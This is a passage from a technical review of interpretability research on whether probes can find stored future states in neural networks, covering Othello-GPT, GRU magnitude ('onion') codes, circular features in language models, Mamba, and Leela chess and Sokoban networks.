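| Study | Linear, colour labels | One hidden layer, colour labels | Linear, relative labels |
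|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.6% | 98.3% | not tried |
| Nanda and colleagues | 75.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 75.8% | not tried | 99.5% |
| *How High Is 0.6?* | 74.5% | 89.2% | 98.6% |

The linear scores agree closely. The non-linear score in the last row is well below the others, although the network was the same one Li and colleagues used. This shows that such a score can depend a lot on how the probe is built and trained.

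*How High Is 0.6?* also introduces a stricter baseline, the score someone could get by predicting the board from where the players had placed their discs, without working out any flips. The linear colour probe falls below this baseline by 30% of the distance between the baseline and the best possible score. If the best possible score is 100%, that puts the baseline at about 80%, close to the best linear result that Li and colleagues obtained. A linear probe with relative labels scores 92% of the way from the baseline to the best possible score, so it must be reading the effects of flips. The paper concludes that the evidence for a model of the board is strongest in the relative frame.

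Relative labels also seem to work beyond standard Othello. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on variants of Othello with altered rules and on mixtures of variants. Linear probes with relative labels worked for every game, though less well in early layers and in networks trained on several games. This is presumably because the players alternate turns in all these games.

Yuan and Søgaard object that probes can exploit spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole, including the spatial relations between squares. They instead trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map that would align one model's activations with another's. The aligned activations were often very similar, with a cosine similarity of 93% for one pair, and they call this stronger evidence for an internal board than the probes gave. That seems doubtful, because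 the aligned models had trained on only 20,000 games, and between 24% and 38% of their predicted moves on random games were illegal. Two networks that tracked only which squares were occupied would also agree with each other. The objection about spurious correlations is a good one against probes alone, but it is weaker where an intervention has the predicted effect.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* that linear probes mostly pick out whatever correlates with correct classification. They prefer sparse autoencoders, which re-express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it could in principle find a "mine" feature before anyone had thought of describing the board that way. A researcher would still have to recognise what the feature meant, and might miss it if they looked only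 for features that matched black or white.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a more negative result. It fine-tunes networks on small sets of new data and tests whether they extrapolate in a way that respects the underlying state, such as the board. Networks trained on Othello almost always predicted legal moves but did not rely on the board when they learned new tasks. This doesn't conflict with the interventions, because a network can use a board to predict legal moves and still not rely on it when training favors something else. But the finding is evidence against treating the board as a general-purpose model of the game. Van Duijn and colleagues still present Othello-GPT as the best-known evidence that a network trained only on sequences can build such a model, with the qualification that it represents squares as mine or yours.

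### Whether language models store such products linearly

The colour probe failed because Othello-GPT did not store the product R × T along its own direction. For two yes-or-no facts, such a product carries the same information as their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of them holds. If a network stored the XOR of every pair of its features linearly, using the wrong frame, as with colour in Othello-GPT, would do little harm, because a linear probe could still read the label directly.

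Some language models may come close to this. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, claimed that a language model that linearly represents two features will also linearly represent their XOR, even when it has no obvious use for it. Marks thought the claim absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) he reported that Shah was right. A commenter on the post suggested how this could happen even if the XOR is not useful to the model. If some neurons respond to both features, they are closer to their limit when the second feature is present, so the network's representation of the first feature depends slightly on the second.

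Othello-GPT is then a counterexample to the most general form of the claim, if it stores whose turn it is linearly, as its alternating attention heads suggest. One possible reason it does not store the colour of each square linearly is the number of dimensions this would require. Nanda estimates that the relative board already uses as many as 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, and a separate direction for each square's colour would add up to 64 more for a variable the network does not need.

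A linear probe may have trouble reading an XOR even when the XOR is linearly readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives linear readout weights for the four groups of neurons in a toy network built to compute the AND of pairs of inputs. The weights are 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3 for reading one input feature, and 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3 for reading the XOR of two features. The norms of these weight vectors are about 6.8 and 16.3, so the XOR needs weights roughly 2.4 times as large. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train probes, which favours the plain feature. A linear probe for the XOR might therefore score poorly with the usual settings even though better weights exist, and premise 2 would then fail as well as premise 3.

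Marks's result also led him to a warning about successful probes. If a researcher trains a probe for feature a on data where feature b is always absent, a and a XOR b are identical on those data, so the probe may learn either one. If it learns the XOR, it will give the opposite answer whenever b is present. Nanda's probe for Black's turns is an Othello version of this. It identifies colour almost perfectly on Black's turns, where it was trained, and tends to reverse the colours on White's turns.

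### How far the case carries over to lookahead

Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves, so its training did not reward looking ahead. The best possible prediction assigns equal probability to every legal move, so it depends only on the present board. All the results above therefore concern a present state and apply to lookahead only by analogy.

Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on games from a set of about 140,000 championship games, in which people were playing to win. When they edited one square at a time in that copy, its predictions depended on many squares besides those that made a move legal, while the predictions of the copy trained on random games depended almost entirely on those squares. If either copy looks ahead, it is more likely to be the one trained on championship games. But its probes were also trained to predict the current board, and even with a hidden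 layer their error never fell below 9.4%.

The choice of frame is a bigger problem for future states than for the present one, because a future state offers more reference points. A researcher can describe a disc that will lie on some square k moves from now by its colour, by whether it will belong to the player who moves now, or by whether it will belong to the player who moves then. Let T′ be the value of T at that later time. If no player has to pass, T′ = (−1)^k × T. For a fixed k, the two relative descriptions therefore differ only by a constant sign, and a linear probe does equally well with both. Colour still differs from them by a sign that changes with T. If a dataset pools several horizons, for instance by labelling the next capture whenever it comes, the sign between the two relative descriptions can also vary, and a probe trained on the wrong one could fail for the same reason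 the colour probe did.

Other evidence also cast doubt on the null result in Othello. The network almost always played legal moves, which is hard to do without tracking the board. Probes with a hidden layer could recover the board, and edits based on them changed the network's moves. The failure of the linear probes therefore needed an explanation, and Nanda looked for one. A failed probe for a planned move usually comes with no such evidence. Good play may have an explanation that doesn't involve planning, so the researcher has less reason to try other labels.

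A hidden-layer probe offers some protection, since it succeeded in Othello even with the colour labels. If it scores much higher than a linear probe, the frame may be wrong. But the hidden-layer probe could compute the product R × T only because a single activation contained both R and T. If the network had stored whose turn it was (T) at another position instead, both probes would have failed on the colour labels, and there would have been no gap between their scores.

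## Sequences stored by magnitude that linear probes cannot read

Premise 4, that the network stores the variable in a format the probe can read, was true of Othello-GPT, where only the labels were wrong. It is false for some of the small networks that Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) studied in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. The labels for these networks were correct and the activation had to contain the information, but linear probes recovered almost none of it. Probes with a hidden layer did little better, although such probes had recovered the board in Othello-GPT even with the wrong labels.

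### Networks that hold their own next outputs

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single activation, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. It cannot look back at earlier tokens, so the state has to contain everything the network will need later. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update each number in the state by the rule

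h(t) = (1 − z(t)) × h(t−1) + z(t) × u(t).

Here u(t) is a candidate value computed from the new token and the old state, and the update gate z(t) lies between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 overwrites the old number with the new one, and a gate near 0 leaves the old number almost unchanged.

The networks had to memorise a sequence and repeat it. Each sequence had one to nine tokens, drawn at random from a set of 30 with repeats allowed. A marker then signalled the start of the repetition, during which the network received its own previous output as its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers on a million sequences. On sequences absent from the training data, the smallest networks repeated 95% without any error, those of size 64 repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated practically all of them.

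Between the last input token and the first output token, the hidden state is the only link between input and output, so it must determine up to nine of the network's upcoming outputs. Experimenters can therefore be certain that a future-state variable is present, which is rarely possible with a language model or a chess network. The network only remembers the sequence and doesn't evaluate consequences, so it isn't looking ahead in the full sense. But a probe for the token three steps ahead has the same form here as in a language model, and a null result can't mean that the information is missing.

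### Three hypotheses about the hidden state

The first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own subspace, or set of directions in the state. To test it, Csordás and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and learned a rotation of the state, along with a rule that assigned each rotated dimension to one position or to none. They then mixed the states of two sequences. For the target "b d a c", one sequence has the correct tokens in positions 2 and 4 and random ones elsewhere, and the other has the correct tokens in positions 1 and 3. If every position has its own subspace, copying the dimensions for positions 1 and 3 from the second state into the first should make the network output "b d a c".

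This worked for the two largest network sizes but not the others, so they tried pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network with feedback could find the stored pair that begins with the token it has just produced and output the second token. That lookup is enough on its own only if no token occurs twice. The pair hypothesis explained the middle-sized networks but not the smallest ones.

The third hypothesis came from looking at the gates, just as the relabelling in Othello-GPT came from looking at a neuron. In a network of size 1,024, different gates closed sharply at different steps, so each step froze its own part of the state. In a network of size 64, all the gates closed together and gradually, so every token was written into the same numbers, each at a smaller scale than the last. Csordás and colleagues proposed that a token's scale marks its position. They called this an onion representation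 because the network can reach a token only by first peeling off the larger ones.

They tested this by editing. For each token they learned a vector E, and for each position j a scale

s(j) = g × γ^j + β × j + b,

where g, γ, β and b are learned separately for each number in the state. To replace the token at position j, they added s(j) × (E[new] − E[old]) to the state and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. The table gives the share of sequences that came out exactly right, averaged over five training runs.

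| Size of state | No edit | Edit by position subspace | Edit by pair subspace | Edit by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

When they fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the learned exponential and linear terms, accuracy fell to 21%. The networks of size 128 look like a mixture, because the pair edit works about half the time. (The introduction of the paper lists size 128 among those with a subspace for each position, but the 1% in its own results contradicts this.)

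### A worked example with a scale of 0.4

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model that uses only this code. It multiplies each new token's vector by 0.4 times the previous token's scale and adds the result to its state. To repeat the sequence, it subtracts the token vectors in the same order and at the same scales. Only the token vectors and the output layer are learned. All five copies they trained repeated every validation sequence correctly.

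Suppose there are three tokens, a, b and c, whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. After "a b c" the state is

a + 0.4b + 0.16c,

or (1, 0.4, 0.16) in coordinates. The output layer picks the token with the largest coordinate, which is a. The model then receives a as input and subtracts it, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.16). Now b is the largest. Subtracting 0.4b leaves (0, 0, 0.16), and the model outputs c.

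The encoding still works when tokens repeat. The sequence "c a c" gives (0.4, 0, 1.16), because c is added twice along the same direction. The largest coordinate is c, so the model outputs c and subtracts 1 from that coordinate, leaving (0.4, 0, 0.16). It then outputs a and subtracts 0.4, which leaves only the second c.

A ratio below one half is enough to make this work for sequences of any length. Let the ratio be γ. The first token contributes 1 to its own coordinate, and the worst case is that all the later tokens are the same, so that their contributions add up on a single rival coordinate. That sum is less than

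γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ),

which is below 1 whenever γ is below one half. At 0.4 the rival can never exceed 0.67. At 0.6 the sequence "a b b b" already fails, since b accumulates 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176 and beats a. Once the model has subtracted the first token, the remaining state is the same kind of sum multiplied by γ, so the argument applies again to the second token, and so on.

This code requires precision. With a ratio of 0.4, the ninth token is scaled by 0.4⁸, or about 0.00066, so noise of that size can destroy it. A smaller ratio separates the layers better but makes the last ones even fainter. Csordás and colleagues found that their networks learned the code easily even with 16-bit numbers, possibly because many numbers in the state store the same information and their rounding errors average out. They do not know how many tokens such a code can hold.

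### What a sweep over the horizon would find

A linear probe for the first token in the toy model would be perfect, because the model's own output layer is a linear readout of that token. For the second token, the best linear probe treats all tokens alike, because they are equally common and interchangeable and the fitting problem is convex. It scores each token as its coordinate times a weight α, plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. If α is positive, the first token always gets the highest score, so the probe is right only when the second token equals the first. With 30 tokens, that happens one time in 30, the same as guessing. If α is negative, the highest score goes to a token that is not in the sequence. The same result holds for the third and later tokens.

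The published probe scores for the real networks do not separate the nine positions, so the accuracy at each position has to be inferred. The networks' output layer is linear, like the probes, and it has to pick out the first token just one step after the state that Csordás and colleagues probed. Training one linear probe for each horizon would therefore probably give high accuracy for the next token and near-chance accuracy for every later one. A researcher could easily conclude that the network represents only the next token, which would underestimate its lookahead by up to eight steps. Probing later in the output phase would seem to confirm the mistake, because after each subtraction the next token becomes the strongest and masks the rest.

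In the toy model, the failed probe's full ranking can still reveal the sequence. After "a b c", a positive α ranks a first, b second and c third. A score that counts only the top answer ignores this order. The ranking breaks down when tokens repeat, and noise would blur it in a real network.

Csordás and colleagues trained probes to produce the whole sequence at once. On networks of size 64, the linear probe scored 1%. This must be the share of whole sequences it got right, because guessing single tokens already gives 3%. A probe could score this low even if it read the first token perfectly. The test set excluded sequences that had occurred in training, and a million random sequences include practically all of the 30 sequences of length one, the 900 of length two and the 27,000 of length three. Almost every test sequence therefore had at least four tokens, and a probe that read the first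 and guessed the others would get practically no whole sequence right.

Two other probes nearly always succeeded. The onion probe, which recovered 97% of sequences, works like the editing method. It picks the strongest token with a small non-linear classifier, subtracts that token's vector at the learned scale for its position, and repeats. A new GRU decoder, trained on the frozen states and given its own outputs as feedback, recovered 98%. Without feedback, the new decoder recovered only 25%, which suggests that the failing probes fail because they cannot subtract each answer before decoding the next.

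### Networks trained without feedback

The 1% result could in principle come from a limitation of the probe, for instance if 64 numbers were too few for any linear readout of nine tokens. Csordás and colleagues ruled this out with a second set of networks of the same sizes, which learned the same task but received a blank token at each step of the output phase instead of their own last output. The table compares the two kinds at size 64.

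| Probe on the final state | Networks with feedback | Networks without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| One hidden layer | 4% | 95% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |
| New decoder, no feedback | 25% | 98% |
| New decoder, with feedback | 98% | 100% |

The linear probe reads the second kind of network well, so it had enough data and capacity, and its failure on the first kind comes from how the network stores the sequence. This comparison is a demanding positive control because the size, task and probe are the same in both columns. The linear editing methods passed a similar check. At size 64, the pair edit worked 95% of the time on networks without feedback and 1% of the time on networks with it.

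The control shows that limited space is only part of the reason the onion code appears. Csordás and colleagues point out that a network with a separate direction for each token at each position needs about 300 directions (30 × 9 is 270), while the onion code needs only 30. But networks without feedback fit a linearly readable code into 64 numbers and repeated every sequence. Feedback makes peeling possible, because a network that does not receive the token it has just produced has no simple way to subtract it. At size 48, where space is tighter, the networks without feedback struggled with the task, and a linear probe recovered only 31% of their sequences.

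The onion probe's accuracy in the table shows that the tokens can be recovered, but it does not identify their format. The probe does almost as well on networks that don't use an onion code, and it gets 100% at size 1,024, where each position has its own subspace. Editing is more informative at size 64, where the scale edit worked 87% of the time on networks with feedback and 41% on those without.

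At larger sizes, even the scale edit no longer distinguishes a magnitude code from separate subspaces. At size 1,024, it works on 94% of sequences with feedback and 98% without. This is because the formula for s(j) gives every number in the state its own decay rate. If the rates differ, a token's vector changes direction from one position to the next, so the supposed magnitude code can imitate separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues give much the same explanation. The case for a true onion code at sizes 48 and 64 therefore rests on three findings together: the gates close in step, the linear edits fail, and the scale edit succeeds.

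On networks with feedback, the linear probe's accuracy climbs from 1% at sizes 48 and 64 to 31% at 128, 89% at 256 and 99% at 1,024. All these networks hold the sequence of future outputs, and only how well a linear probe can read it changes with size. A researcher who had only linear probes could also wrongly conclude that the ability to hold the sequence emerges as networks grow.

### The strong and weak forms of the linear representation hypothesis

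Csordás and colleagues present the onion code as a counterexample to a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features as directions. In the weak form, networks represent some of their features this way. Lee and colleagues attribute the distinction to Lewis Smith (2024). One clear counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is nearly impossible to refute because its defender can always treat a non-linear feature as an exception.

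Premise 4 needs more than the weak form of the hypothesis. A chess network may store the colour of its pieces linearly but store a move it will make in three turns some other way. Yet researchers often apply the hypothesis generally. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and found that a substantial share of the work relies on it to justify linear probes and similar methods.

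Whether the onion code is "non-linear" also depends on which part of the linear representation hypothesis is meant. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of fixed feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers each feature. Their definition of linear representation does not require the vectors to point in different directions. If the features are statements such as "b is the second token", the onion code is linearly represented by this definition, because the toy model's state is a weighted sum of feature vectors, with b for "b is the first token" and 0.4b for "b is the second token".

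A linear probe cannot read the second token from this representation. A probe for "b is the second token" has to give about 1 on 0.4b, the vector for b in second place. It must then give about 2.5 on b, the vector for b in first place, where it should give 0. No choice of weights avoids this, because the two vectors are parallel.

Garg and colleagues also calculate how many dimensions each kind of decoding requires. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. If non-linear decoding is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(m/k) is enough. If the decoding must be linear, the number has to grow almost with the square of k. Neither result fixes the constants, so we can't use them to predict the size at which a GRU should switch formats. But they fit the direction of the switch, since a network that has to store more things at once, as it would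 for a longer plan, needs more dimensions to keep them all linearly readable.

### Circular features

All of the evidence from Csordás and colleagues comes from GRUs, but later summaries have sometimes overstated its scope. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models and attributes the onion result partly to small language models, which Csordás and colleagues did not test. The better evidence about transformers concerns features arranged in a circle.

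Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped the features that sparse autoencoders find in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and looked for groups that could not be split into independent parts. Among them were the days of the week and the months of the year, each laid out in calendar order around a circle. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B got 143 of the 144 month questions right and 29 of the 49 weekday questions. (GPT-2 has the circles too but failed the questions, so a readable structure does not guarantee a working skill.)

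To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation to the point (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is 2π/7 times the number of the day. They then moved the activation's position on the circle to the point for another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation for the other day.

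A plan stored on a circle is much easier to read than one stored as an onion. The circle lies in a flat plane, and an ordinary linear probe with one class per day of the week can read it. If each day's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the activation, the correct day scores 1 and its neighbours, about 51 degrees away, score 0.62. A probe with a single output that tries to predict the day as a number from 1 to 7 fails because the last day lies next to the first. Linear probes also fail on certain yes-or-no labels. A line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a linear probe restricted to the plane can pick out the months from March to June but not the months with 31 days, which are scattered around the circle. A researcher who chose such a label for a planned date could get a null result even though the model had stored the date in a form that a linear probe with a better label would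 read.

Researchers dispute how far the circle is a continuous scale rather than an arrangement of seven points. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" push the activation some way towards the next day, and took this as a sign that the model treats time as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and disagree. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a steady speed, later layers hardly responded near each day and responded abruptly in between. Clock times shifted the activation along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much.

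The activation did encode the time of day, but along a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle. Moving the activation in that direction changed the model's predicted hour by one to two hours, while moving it along the circle had almost no effect. Someone who expected the hour to lie between the days on the circle would have found almost nothing there and could have concluded that the model does not represent the time of day.

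Gupta and colleagues also wrote sentences in which the day could be either of two, such as one about a flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday. The activation mostly stayed on the line from the centre through one of the days, at varying distances from the centre. So magnitude also carries information in transformers, but in the usual way, where a longer vector means more of the same thing, and a linear probe can read that. In the onion code, the length of a token's vector shows the token's place in the sequence, which is why a linear probe fails.

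Lee and colleagues list further exceptions, including a spiral arrangement of numbers that several language models use in two-digit addition. These exceptions are few compared with the features that researchers have found to be linear, but most of those researchers used linear tools.

### Larger networks and state-space models

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they found the onion code only in small networks. It suits a sequence that the network reads back in order or in reverse order, but it can't serve as a general memory, because reaching the fifth token means removing the first four. They suspect that other gated recurrent networks use it, and they have reasons to think transformers and state-space models could, but they tested neither. Their argument for expecting it in large language models is that these models have to fit a very large number of features into a comparatively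 small activation.

Because an onion code has to be read in order, it suits a plan that the network has settled on and will carry out one move at a time. It is poorly suited to a search that compares several lines of play, which has to read from the middle of each. If planning networks do use the code, they probably use it more for decided plans than for the search that produces them, though no experiment has tested this.

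State-space models are the obvious place to look, because they are recurrent and companies and researchers use them at scale. The best known is Mamba, whose state follows the rule

h(t) = A(t) × h(t−1) + B(t) × x(t).

As *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains, a gate called Δ controls both terms. A high value almost erases the old state in favour of the new token, and a low value keeps the old state and writes the new token at low magnitude. This is much like the update gate in a GRU, and a Δ that fell steadily over a sequence would produce an onion code in the same way. But Mamba computes Δ only from the current input to the block, not from the state. In the first block that input is the token itself, so Δ cannot vary with the token's position. Later blocks receive inputs that earlier blocks have processed, and these might carry the position.

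Measurements of Mamba point to the opposite order. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) compared how strongly each earlier token influences the last one in Mamba and in Pythia, a family of transformers. In Mamba, the influence was concentrated in the nearest tokens and fell off with distance exponentially faster than in Pythia. If older tokens fade from the state, the most recent token is its largest, outermost layer. Peeling the layers would then give the sequence backwards, and a linear probe would most easily read the latest input, which would not help predict the next output.

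The idea of a fading sum predates both kinds of model. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) worked out how accurately items can be retrieved from recurrent networks that sum a sequence into a single state, including networks whose weights shrink the state at each step, so that older items gradually fade. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later analysis by Sharma and colleagues that helps show when such a state is linearly readable. In a linear recurrent network, an item that entered s steps ago is stored along its original direction transformed by s applications of the recurrence. If the recurrence only shrinks the state, an item keeps the same direction at every age and a linear readout confuses the ages, as in the onion code. If it also rotates the state, an item can have a different direction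 at each age.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters reconstructed 512-token texts from a single vector. A pure onion code with one shared scale could not do this. Even if each token were stored at half the scale of the one before, the last would have a scale of about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, far below the smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) explains recall in Mamba as a form of hashing, but its simplified model sets the decay A to 1, which removes the differences in scale that an onion code would need. Neither study was designed to look for magnitude codes, so whether any large model stores part of its future this way is still unknown.

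## Where future moves were found in chess and Sokoban networks

Researchers have used small probes to find future moves in the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied and in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Before training the probes, they had to choose which activations to read, how much of the future each label would cover, and which positions to include. Other reasonable choices could have given a null result for the same networks.

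### Puzzles with a predictable third move

The chess network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines its network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues used only the network, which takes one position and gives a probability for each legal move, so any lookahead has to happen in a single pass through its fifteen layers. They count each player's turn as a separate move, and their probe predicted the third move, which is the player's follow-up to the opponent's reply.

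The paper used three thresholds to cut 900,000 puzzles to about 22,500. It dropped a puzzle if the weaker network, which had 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the best line, or if Leela gave less than 50% to any of them. It also required the weaker network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that even a weak player would expect it. Without this condition, the third move would often depend on which reply the opponent chose, and no probe could predict it reliably from the starting position. The thresholds were set by looking at a few puzzles and were not adjusted to improve the later results.

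The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second moves landed on the same square from 47% to 83%. In the puzzles that passed the filter, this usually happened because the player sacrificed a piece and the opponent took it.

### Finding the square

Leela scores a move using only the final activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves (the source) and the one it lands on (the target). Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might also store information about future moves on those moves' source and target squares. They tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They replaced the activation for one square at one layer with the activation from a run on a slightly altered board. If this made the correct move much less likely, the original activation must have held information the network relied on.

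The altered board had to differ from the original in a way that only a strong player would notice. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece. They kept a candidate if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% and the weaker network's log-odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2 (the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p))). They then chose the remaining board that changed the weaker network's output least.

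Patching the target square of the third move after layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, less than a third as much, even though taking the largest effect favours those squares. The 61 squares exclude the altered square, which mattered most in early layers, and the target of the first move, which mattered most in late layers. The third move's target stood out only in the middle layers.

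They found no similar effect on the square of the opponent's reply, and little effect on the source squares. They were unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or removing the opponent's best reply may leave the first move looking as good as before.

### The attention head that suggested the probe

By layer 12, the important information had moved from the third move's target to the first move's target. To find the part of the network that moved it, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. One head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

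Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, that set how much it copies from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in head L12H12 was the one for copying from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that weight alone to zero cut the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

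The head computes the weight from the activations on both squares, by multiplying them together through learned tables. The probe has the same form. Let t₁ and t₃ be the targets of the first and third moves, and h(y) the activation on square y. Then, leaving out a learned constant,

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)),

where U and V each reduce 768 numbers to 32, and the dot multiplies the two short vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The formula is bilinear because it is linear in each activation when the other is held fixed. The experimenter reads t₁ from Leela's own output and gives it to the probe, which then looks for the square that best matches it. A second probe of the same form predicts the source of the third move from its target.

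The target probe reached 92%, against 15% on a random copy. Changing the training settings or the number 32 made almost no difference. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also suggests that one of the filters was stricter than necessary. In that study, the same kind of probe reached up to 79% on puzzles where Leela's last layers override a correct solution. Jenner and colleagues' filter would have removed those puzzles as failures.

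### Simpler probes that might have missed the move

What follows is an inference from the structure of the network and the results above, not a report of experiments.

Linear probes are usually trained on the activation at one chosen position, which in a chess network means one square, such as e4. The third move's target square varies from puzzle to puzzle, so in most puzzles the activation on e4 would not be the relevant one. Averaging all 64 activations would include the relevant one in every puzzle but give it only 1/64 of the weight.

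The researcher could instead join all 64 activations into one vector of 49,152 numbers and train a linear probe to choose among the 64 possible targets. This probe would have about 3.1 million weights but only about 15,750 training examples, if it trained on 70% of the puzzles as Jenner and colleagues did. With more inputs than examples, it would probably memorise the training labels. The bilinear probe has only 49,152 weights in its tables U and V, as many as the joined probe would use for a single target, because it applies the same weights to every square.

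A linear probe could share weights in the same way, by giving each square a score u · h(y) and choosing the highest. This is the most promising of the simple designs, and it might have worked well on puzzles with a single best line. However, it cannot take the first move into account. Suppose the researcher adds the activation on the first move's target as a further input, so that the score becomes

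u · h(y) + v · h(t₁).

The second term is the same for every y, so the softmax cancels it and the probe ranks the squares as before. If Leela considers two lines of play from one position with different first and third moves, the probe must give the same answer for both. Only a product of the two activations can make the answer depend on the first move. Linear probes for disc colour in Othello-GPT failed because of the same kind of product.

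The coordinate frame was unlikely to cause trouble in Leela, because the network's input already marks pieces as the player's own or the opponent's and turns the board so that the player to move is always on the same side. Othello-GPT had to learn to describe pieces this way. A researcher who matched Leela's activations to the standard names of the squares without allowing for the turned board would still have mislabeled the squares on Black's moves.

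### Longer lines and two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues found that nearly all the effects were much weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves had different targets. In those puzzles, setting the key weight in L12H12 to zero had less effect than setting all the others to zero. They tested whether the opponent's square took over the role of the first target in these puzzles, and it did not.

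Cruz sorted the puzzles more finely by numbering the target squares in order of appearance. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, and the third move goes elsewhere. In a "123" puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. L12H12 was the most important head in "112" puzzles and much less important in the others. In "122" and "123" puzzles, no head responded strongly to patching. If most of the filtered puzzles had been of the "123" type, L12H12 would probably not have stood out, and Jenner and colleagues might not have arrived at a bilinear probe.

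The type of puzzle also mattered for later moves. In five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect when the opponent's fourth move had captured on the square where the player's third move landed ("11223"). The effect was barely visible when the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to ("11233"). Averaging over all five-move puzzles would hide this difference. Cruz interpreted the pattern to mean that the network treats the third, fifth and seventh moves similarly, because the same arrangement of squares produced a similar effect wherever it came in the line.

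Probes were less accurate for moves further in the future. They did poorly on the seventh move, though still better than probes on a random network, and Cruz considers seven moves close to the limit of Leela's lookahead. Some of the drop could come from having less data, since there were 2,200 seven-move puzzles compared with about 22,000 for shorter lines. Accuracy also fell sharply in the last layer, presumably because the network only has to output the immediate move.

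Patching a separate square for either of the opponent's moves, the second and the fourth, had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, but probes found information about both moves. Cruz suggests that the network may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching one square at a time does not capture. Patching can therefore produce its own null results, and a researcher who used it to decide where to train probes would have left out variables that probes can read.

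To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Corrupting the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network compares where the two lines lead. L12H12 seemed to handle the lines separately, copying information from each third move to the first move of the same line. This supports the idea that a probe for the third move should take into account which first move it follows. Cruz adds that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

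### Labelling squares instead of moments

In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto marked target squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network trained to play the game by reinforcement learning. The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each action, with each run called a "tick". Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

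They could have probed for the network's action one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on. Instead they attached the future to places, with two labels for every square:

- The approach direction is the direction from which the agent will step onto the square the next time it does so.
- The push direction is the direction in which the agent will push a box off the square the next time it does so.

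Each label has five values: up, down, left, right and never. Neither includes the time of the event, so there is no horizon to choose. Bush and colleagues chose squares as the unit because Sokoban's rules are local, meaning that what happens to a square depends on its neighbours, and because the network's memory has the same grid layout as the board.

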